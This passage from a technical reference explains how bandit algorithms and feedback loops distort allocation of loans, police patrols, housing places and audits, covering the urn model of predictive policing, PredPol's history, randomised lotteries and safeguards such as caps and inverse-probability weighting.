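Under the 1,000/t schedule, B receives 500 × ln(m/n) random trials between round n and a later round m. Collecting 96 new trials therefore takes another 21% of the rounds already run, which is about 2,100 rounds at round 10,000 and about 212,000 at round one million. This means the system takes longer to discover a change as it gets older. With a constant 10% rate, the wait is always about 1,900 rounds.

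Old data make the delay longer. Suppose B's success rate rises from 50% to 70% at round 100,000. By then B has had about 2,800 random trials, with an average success rate of 50%. To lift that average above A's 60%, B needs another 2,800 trials at the new rate, and under the falling schedule it won't get them until about round 27 million. Until then the system chooses A in almost every round, losing an average of 0.1 successes each time. In practice this is lock-in, even though B's chance of selection never reaches zero. With a constant 10% exploration rate, B would overtake A around round 200,000.

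That is still slow. An operator could speed it up by basing the estimates only on recent rounds, but only if those rounds contain enough trials of B. With a constant 10% rate, the last 2,000 rounds include about 100 such trials. Under the falling schedule, they include about ten at round 100,000 and only one at round one million.

UCB1 and Thompson sampling have the same weakness, since they too test an option less and less often once its record looks settled. The system would soon notice if A got worse, because it tries A all the time, but it misses improvements in an option it has all but stopped trying. A lender or platform that expects such improvements therefore has a reason to keep exploring at a constant rate, even though this means permanently giving some decisions to options that look worse.

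### When the greedy rule is enough

Besides burdening the people involved, exploration takes extra engineering and may be impossible when users make the choices themselves, as Slivkins and colleagues point out. The greedy rule would be preferable if the ordinary variety of cases supplied the missing evidence without exploration.

In the model of Kannan and colleagues, pay-offs are a linear function of each case's features. An adversary chooses the features in each round to mislead the system, but small random noise with standard deviation σ then shifts every feature. If one function covers all options, the greedy rule's regret over T rounds is at most of the order of √(dT)/σ², ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows.

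The noise keeps the selected cases varied enough to reveal the effect of every feature, even though the system gets outcome data only for the cases it selects. It also means that when an option is truly the best, it is sometimes best by a clear margin. In those cases, a system with roughly correct estimates will choose it and learn more about it.

If each option has its own function, the number of initial observations the proof requires grows as 1/σ¹², so halving the noise multiplies it by 4,096. The true requirement may be far lower, but Kannan and colleagues prove that it grows as the noise shrinks. In their counterexample, two options follow the same function and one has slightly better cases on average. When the noise is too small for the amount of initial data, the greedy rule has a fixed positive probability of picking the option with the worse cases in nearly every round.

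The assumptions can fail in real allocation. Many features don't vary by small amounts. An applicant either has had a bank account or hasn't, and if the lender refuses everyone who hasn't, slight differences in income won't reveal how that group would have repaid. The group in the example by Jiang and colleagues is an extreme case because it shared no features with the rest of the population. The learner in the model also has to choose an option in every round and always sees a result, whereas a lender can refuse everyone and see no repayment results.

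The linear form matters too. Slivkins and colleagues find that if similar cases have similar pay-offs but no simple formula connects them, the greedy rule fails on almost all problems, however varied the cases are. Even with a linear formula, the rule can fail if the cases vary in too few ways. An operator relying on natural variety would have to check that the cases the system selects vary in the features that matter, and that the formula also holds for the people the system refuses.

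A large supply of options can replace varied cases, as in the result by Bayati and colleagues on random subsamples. Stanford HAI's article about that work, *When “Greedy” Is Good* (2021), gives part of the reason. The greedy rule discards weak options early and keeps testing the strong ones against each other, which Bayati calls "free" exploration.

### When satisfied users attract similar users

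Even deliberate exploration can fail if the results change who arrives next. *Bandit Learning with Positive Externalities* (Shah, Blanchet and Johari, 2018) studies a platform that shows each new user one option without knowing what the user likes. The pay-off is zero if the user doesn't like that kind of option. The more successes an option has had, the more likely the next user is to like it. A news site that satisfies liberal readers, for example, tends to attract more of them.

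Suppose A satisfies 60% of the users who like it and B satisfies 50%. In the simplest version of the model, the chance that a newcomer likes an option is its past successes plus its starting popularity, divided by the total for all options. Let each start with a popularity of 1, and suppose B gets nine successes before A gets any (invented figures). A newcomer then likes A with probability 1/11 and B with probability 10/11. Showing A succeeds only 5.5% of the time, against 45% for B. B therefore looks much better in the data, although A satisfies a larger share of the users who like it.

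A UCB rule makes this worse. Each time it shows A to someone who wanted B, A's average falls and the next trial of A comes later. By then B has collected more successes and attracted more users who want it, so A's next trial is less likely to succeed. Shah and colleagues prove that, with positive probability, the best option never has a success, so expected regret grows in proportion to time.

Exploring more at the beginning doesn't solve the problem. A rule that chooses at random for a while and then commits to the option with the most successes still lets the population drift towards B during the random phase. When the attraction between similar users is strong enough, this rule's regret also grows in proportion to time.

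The remedy that Shah and colleagues propose, Balanced Exploration, equalises successes instead of trials:

1. The operator sets a target number of successes, slightly larger than the logarithm of the total number of rounds.
2. In each round, the system shows the option with the fewest successes so far, until every option has reached the target.
3. It then commits to the option that needed the fewest trials to get there.

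Because the options' successes stay nearly equal, none of them can shift the population far towards its own users, and the number of trials each one needs is a fair measure of its quality. Regret under this rule grows at very close to the lowest rate any rule can achieve in the model. The operator needs to know the total number of rounds but not the strength of the attraction.

In simulations with 30,000 rounds and two options, with success rates of 50% and 30%, the target was about 48 successes for each option. The rule performed robustly, while random exploration followed by a commitment appeared to do as badly as UCB. A refined version that drops weak options early has a slightly better theoretical guarantee, but it was sensitive to its settings.

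Balanced Exploration has drawbacks that matter when the options are people or groups. During the exploration phase, it gives the most rounds to the option that succeeds least often. It then stops exploring, so it would miss any later improvement. The model also treats a shift of the whole user population towards the most profitable option as a success, which a public service might consider a failure.

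### A bias towards steady results

ε-greedy can also treat two equally good options very differently. Haupt and Narayanan (2026), in *Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand*, compare an option that always pays 0 with one that pays +1 or −1 with equal probability. The averages are the same, so an algorithm that cared only about averages would have no reason to prefer either one. Yet ε-greedy with a falling rate ends up choosing the steady option almost all the time.

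This happens because the system corrects for good luck faster than for bad luck. With an exploration rate of 10%, the variable option gets 95% of rounds while its observed average is above zero and 5% while it is below. If cancelling out a streak takes 20 more trials, the system needs about 21 rounds after a lucky streak and about 400 after an unlucky one. The variable option therefore spends most of its time with an estimate that is too low. The imbalance gets worse as the exploration rate falls.

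The proof covers a steady option with a constant pay-off and rivals whose pay-offs vary continuously and symmetrically around the same average. It also requires the exploration rate to fall towards zero slowly enough that total exploration has no limit. In simulations, the algorithm also preferred steadier options when every option varied. In one simulation, the steady option was worse, and the algorithm still chose it more than half the time after 1,000 rounds.

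Haupt and Narayanan suggest that a lender using such an algorithm could disadvantage minority applicants whose credit histories vary more. They don't test this on lending data, and the argument depends on what the lender measures. If the lender records only repayment or default, two groups with the same repayment rate also have the same variance, so this bias doesn't arise between them. It could arise if the lender records profit, which can vary more for one group than for another with the same average.

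Inverse-probability weighting removes the bias from the estimates by counting each observation in proportion to one divided by its chance of having been collected, but in the simulation it made the algorithm prefer the variable option. Dividing by the square root of that chance instead removed any preference for or against the variable option, but only with two options and plenty of exploration. Adding a large enough UCB-style bonus for uncertainty worked with any number of equally good options.

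### Unequal shares for equal options

Regret doesn't measure how an algorithm divides rounds between equally good options, since any division earns the same. *Bandit Allocational Instability* (Chen and Lu, 2026) therefore introduces a second measure, allocation variability. When the same algorithm is run many times on the same problem, the number of rounds each option receives can differ from run to run. Allocation variability is the standard deviation of that count for the option whose count varies most. With two options and 5,000 rounds, it is zero if each option gets 2,500 rounds in every run, and 2,500 if one option gets every round in half the runs and none in the other half.

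Chen and Lu ran 20,000 simulations of Thompson sampling, each with 5,000 rounds, on two options that both had a 50% success rate. Across the simulations, the number of trials that one option received ranged from nearly 0 to nearly 5,000. If the options were two equally good creators on a video platform, one could get most of the audience by luck alone.

They prove that no algorithm can keep both measures low. Let R be an algorithm's regret and S its allocation variability after T rounds, each taken on the problem where it is largest. If R grows more slowly than T, then R × S must grow at least as fast as T^(3/2). The slowest R can grow is √T, and an algorithm that achieves this rate must have S proportional to T, which is as large as S can be. The logarithmic rates above apply when the gap between the options is fixed, whereas the worst case includes gaps so small that T rounds barely reveal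 them.

An algorithm with low regret has to react strongly to small differences in the data. When the options are nearly equal, those differences are mostly noise, so the share the algorithm gives each option follows the noise.

An operator can choose a point on this trade-off with UCB-f, a generalised form of UCB1 that replaces the bonus with f(t)/√n_i. Setting f(t) to √(2 ln t) gives UCB1. A faster-growing f makes the system explore more, which steadies the shares but increases regret. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, reducing worst-case variability tenfold increases worst-case regret tenfold.

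For two identical options, a hard cap limits the problem more efficiently. A 75% cap keeps each option's share between 25% and 75% of rounds, and no reward is lost as long as their pay-offs are equal. If one option is better, the cap again causes a permanent loss and regret grows in proportion to T, so the theorem no longer applies.

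## Both safeguards applied to one feedback loop: the patrol model

Ensign and colleagues built a mathematical model with one officer and two districts, A and B, to study how patrols in a district can lead to more patrols there. The model is simple enough that a few lines of algebra show where the patrols end up with a cap, with random exploration, and with neither.

### An urn of recorded incidents

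The model treats the department's records as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each district. Each ball stands for one recorded incident. A day runs as follows:

1. The department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the district of that colour and puts the ball back.
2. The officer discovers an incident with a fixed probability, which is that district's true crime rate.
3. If the officer discovers an incident, the department adds another ball of the same colour. Otherwise the urn stays as it was.

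A district with 60% of the records therefore has a 60% chance of getting the next patrol. In the basic version, the department learns of incidents only from its own patrols.

The system goes wrong even though dispatch is random and each district always has some chance of a visit. Suppose the two districts have equal crime rates and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. Every long-run split of the patrols is then equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that one district ends up with more than three-quarters of them. Starting with ten balls of each colour makes extreme splits rarer, but the result still depends on luck because nothing in the process moves the split back towards one half.

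If the rates differ, the outcome is worse. Ensign and colleagues prove that the district with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols, regardless of luck and however small the difference. With rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, B's share of patrols tends to 100%.

### The long-run share under four rules

Let λ_A and λ_B be the two crime rates, p the share of patrols that go to B, and x the share of recorded incidents that come from B. The urn settles when new balls arrive in the same proportion as the balls already in it:

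x = pλ_B / [pλ_B + (1 − p)λ_A].

The dispatch rule determines how p depends on x. Solving the two relations together gives the long-run share, or fixed point.

Without a safeguard, patrols follow the records, so p = x. The equation then reduces to x(1 − x)(λ_B − λ_A) = 0, and when the rates differ, its only solutions are 0 and 1. If B has the higher rate, x moves away from 0 and towards 1. At an even split, for example, 52.4% of new balls come from B, which raises B's share of patrols and makes the next balls slightly more likely to come from B.

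With a 75% cap, patrols follow the records until district B receives 75% of them. B then supplies 0.75 × 0.11 = 0.0825 incidents per patrol day and A supplies 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025, so 76.7% of new records come from B. Because that is above the cap, B's share of patrols stays at 75%.

The department sends 10% of patrols to a district chosen at random with equal probability and uses the urn to assign the rest. This resembles ε-greedy, except that the other 90% are split in proportion to the records instead of all going to the leading district. Now p = 0.9x + 0.05, and the fixed-point equation becomes p² + 0.05p − 0.5 = 0. Its positive solution is about 0.683, so B gets about 68.3% of patrols.

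If the department adjusts its records for how often it visited each district, new records arrive in proportion to the districts' crime rates. B's share then settles at its share of the crime, 0.11/(0.10 + 0.11), or 52.4%.

Ensign and colleagues derive the first and last of these results. The figures for the cap and the random share, and those in the table for rates of 10% and 40%, are this reference's own calculations from their model.

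| Rule | B's share of patrols, rates 10% and 11% | B's share of patrols, rates 10% and 40% |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 100% | 100% |
| 75% cap | 75% | 75% |
| A tenth of patrols at random, uncorrected records | 68.3% | 93.5% |
| Corrected records | 52.4% | 80% |

The cap produces the same split in both columns because the operator set it in advance. Without corrected records, any difference in crime rates eventually pushes the favoured district to the cap. A 60% cap would come closer to the right split when the rates are 10% and 11%, but when they are 10% and 40%, it would hold B at 60% instead of the 80% it should get. An 80% cap would allow the right split in the second case but let B drift up to 80% in the first. To choose the right cap, the operator would already need to know the crime rates.

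Random patrols do respond to the rates, but they only reduce the distortion. If the department sent half its patrols at random, B would get 52.4% in the first case, which happens to be almost right. In the second case, B would get 70%, which is too low.

The long-run outcome can also take a very long time to reach. In the 10% and 11% case, ignoring luck, B's records grow about k^1.1-fold in the time A's grow k-fold. If each district starts with 100 records, B's share reaches 75% only when the department holds about 24 million records. Over any realistic period, the starting records would mostly determine how a department divides patrols between two such similar districts. If 90% of those records came from A, A's share of patrols would stay close to 90% for years, even though B has slightly more crime. A 75% cap would immediately raise B's share of patrols from 10% to 25%, which is still less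 than half of its proportional share.

### Correcting for where the officers went

Random patrols alone can't correct the urn, because it uses counts as if they were rates. The patrols supply records from A, but the system still treats a district with few records as one with little crime.

Ensign and colleagues correct this by discarding some of the records. After each discovery, the department draws a second ball and adds a ball for the discovery only if the two differ in colour. If 90% of the balls belong to B, the department keeps, on average, one in ten of the incidents it discovers in B and nine in ten of those it discovers in A.

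In the earlier example of two districts with equal crime, 90 patrols found nine incidents and ten patrols found one. If B is the district with 90 patrols, the discards leave each district with 0.9 records on average, so the records correctly show no difference in crime. But the department discards an average of 8.2 of its ten records.

Weighting achieves the same balance while keeping all of B's incidents instead of a tenth of them. The department divides each incident by the chance of a patrol where it was recorded. B's nine incidents divided by 0.9 make ten, and A's single incident divided by 0.1 also makes ten. This is called inverse-probability weighting. Ensign and colleagues equate it with a method that Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952 for surveys in which some people are more likely to be sampled than others. Researchers have since applied it to tax audits.

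The proof takes one line. If district i has a probability p_i of receiving a patrol and a crime rate of λ_i, its average contribution per day is

p_i × λ_i × (1/p_i) = λ_i.

The patrol probability cancels out, so the estimate is correct on average however unequal the patrols are, as long as every district's probability is above zero. A district that patrols never visit has no recorded incidents to weight, and those incidents can't be calculated from other districts' records.

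Estimates become unreliable well before a district's chance of being patrolled reaches zero. Suppose a department estimates a district's rate from 1,000 patrol days, and the true rate is 10%. If the district gets half the patrols, the standard error of the weighted estimate is about 1.4 percentage points. With 1% of the patrols, it is about ten points, as large as the rate itself. The department would then expect ten visits and one discovery. About 37% of the time, it would discover nothing and estimate the rate at zero. One discovery would count as 100 incidents and give an estimate of 10%, and two would give 20%.

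If an estimate of zero also set the next patrol schedule, the district would get no more patrols. Sending a tenth of patrols at random prevents this. With two districts, each has at least a 5% chance of being patrolled, so no recorded incident counts as more than 20. When the rates are 10% and 11%, this rule and the corrected records together give B 52.1% of patrols, close to the 52.4% it would get from a purely proportional split.

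Spreading the same tenth of patrols over 100 districts guarantees each district only 0.1% of patrols, so one incident could count as 1,000. Ensign and colleagues expect their correction to extend to many districts but warn that such small probabilities may cause technical difficulties. A department could visit each district more often, combine neighbouring districts or wait longer for reliable estimates.

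A cap and a correction can also work together. With rates of 10% and 40% and a 60% cap, B accounts for 86% of incidents in the raw records and 80% after weighting. The cap still holds B's share of patrols at 60%, but the department can now see how far that is from the proportional split and decide whether the difference is justified.

### The Oakland simulations

The urn model grew out of a study of police records. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, in 2010 with an independent estimate of where drug use occurred. They built the estimate from a national health survey and a synthetic population, a computer-generated list of residents that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but arrests were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as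 many arrests as places outside them.

Lum and Isaac then ran the arrest data through an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police departments. PredPol adapted the algorithm from earthquake models. Each location has a background crime rate, and every recorded crime raises the forecast there for a while, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. The locations with the highest forecasts get extra patrols the next day.

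In the simulation, which covered every day of 2011, the algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. This part involved no feedback, since the algorithm only reproduced the imbalance in the arrest data. To add feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would record 20% more crimes wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed those extra crimes into later forecasts. The gap between forecasts for targeted and untargeted places then widened over time.

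One could object that the health survey placed drug use where people lived, whereas police make arrests where people buy and sell. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, for which home addresses are a reasonable proxy. It adds that the feedback result doesn't depend on the survey, because extra discoveries in the targeted places would make even perfectly representative records unrepresentative. That reply is sound for the direction of the effect, but the size of the effect comes from the 20% figure, which is an assumption.

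Ensign and colleagues used the same data for their urns. They took the two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents and a third chosen at random. They set the starting number of balls from the police records and the crime rates from the estimates of drug use.

| District | Starting balls | Estimated incidents per day |
|---|---|---|
| Most recorded incidents | 609 | 3.69 |
| Second most | 379 | 2.82 |
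| Randomly chosen | 7 | 2.36 |

The police records showed 87 times as many incidents in the first district as in the randomly chosen one, but its estimated daily rate was only 1.6 times as high. The first district should get 56.7% of patrols when paired with the second and 61.0% when paired with the randomly chosen one, in proportion to the districts' estimated rates.

The researchers simulated each pair 1,000 times over 1,000 days. They also removed each ball with a 1% probability per day, to imitate a system that trains only on recent data. Removing balls keeps the urn from growing indefinitely, so new records keep their influence, unlike in the basic model. It also makes complete lock-in possible, because a district that loses its last ball will never get another patrol.

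With uncorrected records, the first district's share of patrols converged to 100% in both pairings. The shares appeared to converge to the correct values when the discards were applied, even when the urn started with 609 balls for one district and 7 for the other.

### Incidents that residents report

Police departments also learn about crime from residents' calls, which don't depend on where officers are, so Ensign and colleagues added reported incidents to the urn. When discoveries and reports had equal weight, the patrols no longer all went to one district, but they still settled on the wrong split. The paper's formula gives the first Oakland district about 60% of patrols when paired with the second, instead of the correct 56.7%, and about 66% when paired with the random one, instead of 61.0%.

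The remaining error is small when the rates are similar. For rates of 10% and 11%, the formula gives B 53.6% of patrols, which is 1.2 percentage points too high. For rates of 10% and 40%, it gives B 86.9%, almost seven points too high. Ensign and colleagues point out that forecasts help a department most when districts differ, which is also when the feedback matters most.

The correction has to treat residents' reports differently from officers' discoveries. Patrols don't produce residents' reports, so discarding those reports because officers often visit the area would create a new bias. The department therefore has to record how it learned of each incident, or it can't tell which records to adjust.

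### Repairing PredPol from outside

Ensign and colleagues next replaced the urn with PredPol's published algorithm. Each day it trained on the previous 180 days of incidents and forecast a rate for each of two districts. The simulation then sent the officer to one district at random, with probability proportional to its forecast rate. The researchers ran each version 300 times, with each run covering one simulated year.

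Without a correction, the forecasts varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct ratio. The researchers then filtered the data before the algorithm used it, keeping each discovered incident with a probability equal to the other district's share of the forecast. With this filter, the forecasts fluctuated around the correct ratio. Adding reported incidents to the data did not stop the runaway behaviour without the filter, but filtering only the discovered incidents again brought the forecasts close to the correct ratio.

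Because the filter changes only the inputs, a department could apply it to software whose code it can't inspect. But the filter needs the probability of each patrol, which in the simulation came from the random draw. Software that only lists the highest-ranked locations makes no such draw, so places below the cut-off have no known chance of a visit. A department using such a list would have to add random patrols and log their probabilities before it could weight the results.

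Randomness can also show whether a feedback loop exists. In *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, Wager, Chamandy and colleagues propose adding a little random noise to each published prediction and checking whether the next prediction changes with it. The noise is unrelated to anything in the outside world, so it can affect the next prediction only through feedback. They tried the method on a predictive system in a live search engine.

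The noise must be large enough for its effect to be measured. In the simplest version, the standard error of the estimated feedback is the natural spread of the predictions divided by the spread of the noise and by the square root of the number of predictions. If the noise has a tenth of the natural spread, reducing that error to 0.1 takes 10,000 independent predictions. Even then, a feedback strength of 0.1, where raising today's prediction by ten units raises the next one by one unit, would be hard to distinguish from chance.

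### Should patrols be proportional to crime?

The corrected model counts as a success because it meets Ensign and colleagues' goal of patrols in proportion to the crime in each district. They reason that a city with exactly enough officers to stop every crime would need to distribute them this way. Few cities have that many officers, and other goals lead to different allocations.

A department that wanted to find the most incidents would send every patrol to B. At rates of 10% and 11%, it would find 110 incidents per 1,000 patrols, compared with 107.5 under the 75% cap and about 105 under the proportional split. By the usual standard of regret, the runaway loop therefore ends at the best policy, and the correction increases regret. This holds only if the thousandth patrol in B is as likely to find an incident as the first, which is unlikely in a real district.

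Missed incidents are therefore not the only objection to the loop. People in B would face all the police attention, and people in A would get no patrols, because of a one-point difference in crime. The uncorrected records would also mislead anyone who used them for another purpose, because they would make it look as if nearly all crime occurs in B. With corrected records, the department can soundly estimate both crime rates and then choose to concentrate patrols, divide them evenly or follow some other rule.

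Patrols may also prevent crime, an effect the model leaves out. If an officer's presence deters offenders, a district's crime rate depends on how many patrols it receives, so there is no single fixed rate to estimate. As with the lender whose high interest rates cause defaults, even correctly weighted data would then show only the crime rates under the current patrol schedule.

### When the records themselves are skewed

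The correction also assumes that officers in each district discover incidents at the true crime rate. Suppose both districts have the same amount of crime, but officers stop more people in B and so record 20 incidents per 100 visits there, compared with ten in A (invented figures). Weighting corrects for the number of visits but not for how officers behave during them. B would settle at two-thirds of patrols, and more data of the same kind would keep confirming that figure. Random patrols wouldn't help, because officers on those patrols would record incidents the same way.

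Relying on residents' reports brings a different bias. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) cites US government figures showing that victims reported fewer than half of violent and property crimes to police in 2022. According to an earlier government report, Black, Latino and lower-income victims were more likely to report crimes than white and higher-income ones. Poorer districts could therefore have more recorded crimes than richer districts with the same amount of crime, even without police patrols.

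Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions might stop working if records don't track true crime rates. To detect that mismatch, a department would need evidence from outside its own files, such as the health survey that Lum and Isaac used.

### What became of PredPol

The Oakland studies simulated what PredPol's algorithm would do with drug arrests, which depend heavily on where officers look. But the company mainly sold forecasts of property crime, according to *What Works in American Policing*, an overview from the US think tank R Street. Victims report much of that crime themselves, so the feedback loop should be weaker than in the drug simulations, though the urn model suggests it wouldn't disappear.

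The evidence that PredPol reduced crime was weak. R Street describes a favourable 2015 study, with field trials in Los Angeles and Kent, England, but notes that several of its authors had a financial stake in the company. The inspector general of the Los Angeles Police Department later found too little data to show any reduction in crime, and the department dropped the software in 2020. Santa Cruz, the California city where PredPol was founded, banned predictive policing the same year.

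PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. The Markup later compared 23,631 of the company's 2018 forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crimes reported to the police, and fewer than 100 matched. This is evidence of poor accuracy, but it can't show a feedback loop, because the forecasts could affect the data used for later forecasts only if police acted on them. Plainfield officials said that they had never used the forecasts to direct patrols and that officers' visits to 129 forecast locations were coincidental.

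In 2023 The Markup reported that Geolitica would close at the end of the year and that its customers were moving to SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter. SoundThinking hired Geolitica's engineers and planned to use some of its algorithms, but said it had not bought any crime-prediction code. It had already acquired HunchLab, a rival product, in 2018. Azavea, HunchLab's original developer, says in *Why We Sold HunchLab* that it based forecasts on public reports of crime, not arrests, and tracked patrol time to prevent over-patrolling.

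SoundThinking's current patrol product, ResourceRouter, takes a similar approach. It was still one of the company's six main tools at the end of 2024. SoundThinking's *ResourceRouter Crime Modelling Policy* (2021) describes runaway feedback loops and says the company will try not to let the model "create its own data". The company's main defence is to leave out most offences that police discover for themselves, such as drug crimes. This removes much of the feedback, provided the remaining reports don't depend on where officers patrol.

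The product also includes a kind of cap. SoundThinking's *A Citizen's Guide to ResourceRouter* (2021) describes a timer that alerts officers after 15 minutes in an area and a meter that counts visits. The 15 minutes are a recommendation, so this is weaker than a hard cap. Limiting the length of one visit also wouldn't stop the software from choosing the same area on every shift. SoundThinking's *ResourceRouter Frequently Asked Questions* says the company also limits repeated assignments to the same location, but gives no figure. None of the three documents mentions random visits to areas with low forecasts. If the software underrates such an area, the correction has to come from residents' calls, gunshot sensors where the city has them, or the other local data in the model.

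## Who bears the cost, and whether the safeguard can be checked

When the options are people, a hard cap or random exploration can deny someone a place in a programme, or put someone through a tax audit that finds nothing. The two safeguards differ in how they distribute these harms and in how easily an outsider can confirm that the operator is following the rule.

### The argument for a lottery

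Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that fairness often requires randomness. They start from three premises: people have claims to scarce goods, a lottery respects those claims when an institution cannot meet them all, and always selecting the same people stops decision-makers from learning.

The idea of a claim used here comes from the philosopher John Broome. A person has a claim to a good when fairness, not just the general benefit, is a reason to give it to her. Need, desert and merit can all ground a claim. Suppose two patients who are alike in every relevant way both need the only available kidney. Once the hospital has given it to one of them, a utilitarian has nothing more to say about the other, but Broome thinks her claim remains.

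Critics object that nobody can say precisely which reasons count as claims or how strong each claim is. Jain and colleagues reply that every method of allocation faces this problem, including one that maximises total benefit. That is true, but their reply doesn't tell the operator how to weight the claims. The premise that people have claims to what is being allocated also doesn't hold everywhere. A lender could reasonably deny that it owes anyone a loan, and nobody has a claim to a police patrol. Jain and colleagues themselves exclude criminal justice, because a court must judge each defendant without comparing them with others.

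When two people have equal claims, a lottery gives them the same chance, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction". He argues that if equal claims require equal chances, someone with a slightly weaker claim can hardly deserve no chance at all. He therefore weights the lottery by the strength of each claim. Ranking people and serving the top of the list doesn't meet this standard, because everyone below the cut-off has no chance.

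The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery can produce a great unfairness when claims are very unequal. Jain and colleagues illustrate this with two patients whose chances of surviving after a transplant are 99% and 1%. The weaker patient wins 1% of the time, and the recipient's chance of survival is then 98 percentage points lower than if the stronger patient had won. If the patients' chances were 51% and 49%, the weaker patient would win 49% of the time, with a loss of two points. The expected loss is 0.98 points in both cases, so Hooker's objection must concern the rare draw in which a patient who would almost certainly have lived loses to one who will almost certainly die, rather than the average loss.

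Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery, which gives some places to the strongest claims and draws lots for the rest among people near the cut-off. They tested it on Swiss unemployment records, using a hypothetical programme meant for people who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. The programme had places for a quarter of the people in the records. Picking the top quarter by predicted risk was right about 63% of the time. Giving half the places to the top eighth and drawing lots for the other half among the next quarter lowered that rate by only 0.8%.

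The third premise concerns repeated decisions. If many employers use the same ranking, they all reject the same people and never find out whether the ranking is wrong. Jain and colleagues note that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies use one hiring vendor, HireVue. In an invented example, four employers each interview a quarter of the same applicants. With one shared ranking, 75% of applicants get no interview anywhere, compared with 32% if each employer runs a separate unweighted lottery. Jain and colleagues simulated much milder partial lotteries. With at least three decision-makers, giving up 2% of expected benefit cut the proportion of people rejected everywhere by more than 20%.

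However, an operator may learn very little from a lottery designed for fairness. In the worked example of lock-in, option A's estimated success rate was zero, so a lottery weighted by the estimates would never select it. A partial lottery also leaves out everyone far below the cut-off. Jain and colleagues propose another version that trains several models on different samples of the data and weights each person by how many models rank her near the top. It loses even less accuracy, but models trained on the same one-sided records can all make the same mistake, and a person whom no model ranks highly has no chance of selection. To discover such mistakes, an operator has to guarantee a minimum chance of selection that doesn't depend on the estimates.

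### Using some people for the benefit of others

That guarantee needs a different justification. A person's claim is a reason to include her for her own sake, whereas including her for the sake of learning is meant to help people who apply later, which is the sacrifice Kannan and colleagues warned about.

Who loses from exploration depends on what the system allocates. If it allocates a benefit, such as a housing place, the person selected for exploration gains, and a higher-ranked person who would otherwise have had the place loses. If it allocates a burden, such as an audit, the person selected loses. A loan can be either, since a borrower who defaults may end up worse off than if the lender had refused.

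One defence of random exploration is that everyone faces the same risk before the draw and gains from a more accurate system. This works for taxpayers, who file every year, but less well for someone who applies for emergency housing once. Jain and colleagues argue that the sacrifice may be illusory, because an uncertain ranking doesn't establish that the displaced person had the stronger claim. Their argument is convincing near the cut-off, where a slightly different model would have reversed the order, but much weaker for someone at the very top of the list. An operator can therefore reduce the unfairness by mostly displacing people whose ranking is in doubt.

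### When the quota is already full

Unlike a lottery, a cap can be unfair to people who apply late. Suppose a housing programme has 100 places a year and allows at most 40 to any one district (invented figures). One district fills its 40 places by September. In October the programme refuses a family from that district whose need is the greatest of the year. In November it accepts a family from another district whose need is much lower. The first family would have got a place if it had applied in January.

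Exploration might also have denied that family its place, but only through a draw that it had some chance of winning. The family had no chance once the quota was full, and only late applicants from the capped district are refused for this reason.

The programme could collect applications until a deadline and then rank them within the cap. It would refuse the district's weakest applicants instead of its latest ones, but families in urgent need would have to wait. It could also limit probabilities instead of counts, so that applicants' chances don't depend on when they apply, but the total number of places would then vary. If 400 applicants from the district each have a 10% chance, the expected number of places is 40, with a standard deviation of 6. A programme with exactly 40 beds would need a reserve to use this method.

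In *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need*, Wilder and Welle (2024) develop a method of this kind that calculates each person's chance of receiving help separately, so it can handle people who arrive one at a time. The method addresses a gap in what many public services know. An agency that always helps the people at highest risk may predict accurately who will end up in hospital or jail, but it never finds out whether its help makes a difference, because it has no comparable people who weren't helped.

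A randomised trial would answer the question, but agencies are often unwilling to deny help to people at high risk. Wilder and Welle look for a compromise. If p is a person's chance of getting help, they choose the chances that minimise the average of

1/p + 1/(1 − p),

which determines how uncertain the estimate of the programme's effect will be when nothing is known about how outcomes vary. The agency sets a budget and a minimum level of service to high-need people. Each person's chance must also stay between a small floor and a matching cap just below 100%.

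A compromise can work well because the formula's value rises slowly until p gets close to 100%. It is 4 when a high-need person's chance is 50%, 6.25 at 80% and 101 at 99%. The agency can therefore favour people in need quite strongly with little loss of learning, provided it stays well short of certainty.

Wilder and Welle tested the method on records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where Welle works in the human services department. One dataset covered 9,213 people eligible for housing assistance, and the outcome to prevent was frequent emergency-room visits. The other covered 76,052 people released from jail, and the outcome to prevent was a return to jail. They simulated a programme that cut these outcomes by 10% and could serve 15%, 30% or 45% of people. The method achieved 90% of the best possible targeting and needed about 1.5 to 3 times as many people as a randomised trial to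 detect the effect. The usual alternative, comparing people just above and just below a strict cut-off, needed 4 to 10 times as many and would measure the effect only for people near the cut-off.

People just above the old cut-off lose the most, because some of their chance of selection goes to people just below it. The programme's effect was simulated, so the results show how efficiently an agency could learn, but not whether any real service works.

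An agency may not need very precise estimates. *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* (Casacuberta and Hardt, 2026) shows that for natural distributions of treatment effects, the number of people needed for a near-optimal allocation grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable error. Estimating every group's effect to within ε takes a number proportional to 1/ε². Ignoring constants, at an error of 0.1 a near-optimal allocation would require a tenth as many people as estimating every effect, so the agency could stop experimenting on people much sooner.

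### Auditing taxpayers

In tax enforcement, random exploration burdens the people it selects, many of whom have done nothing wrong. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has traditionally run two kinds of audit. Operational audits target returns that look likely to understate the tax due. National Research Program audits examine a random sample of returns almost line by line to estimate the "tax gap", the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay on time.

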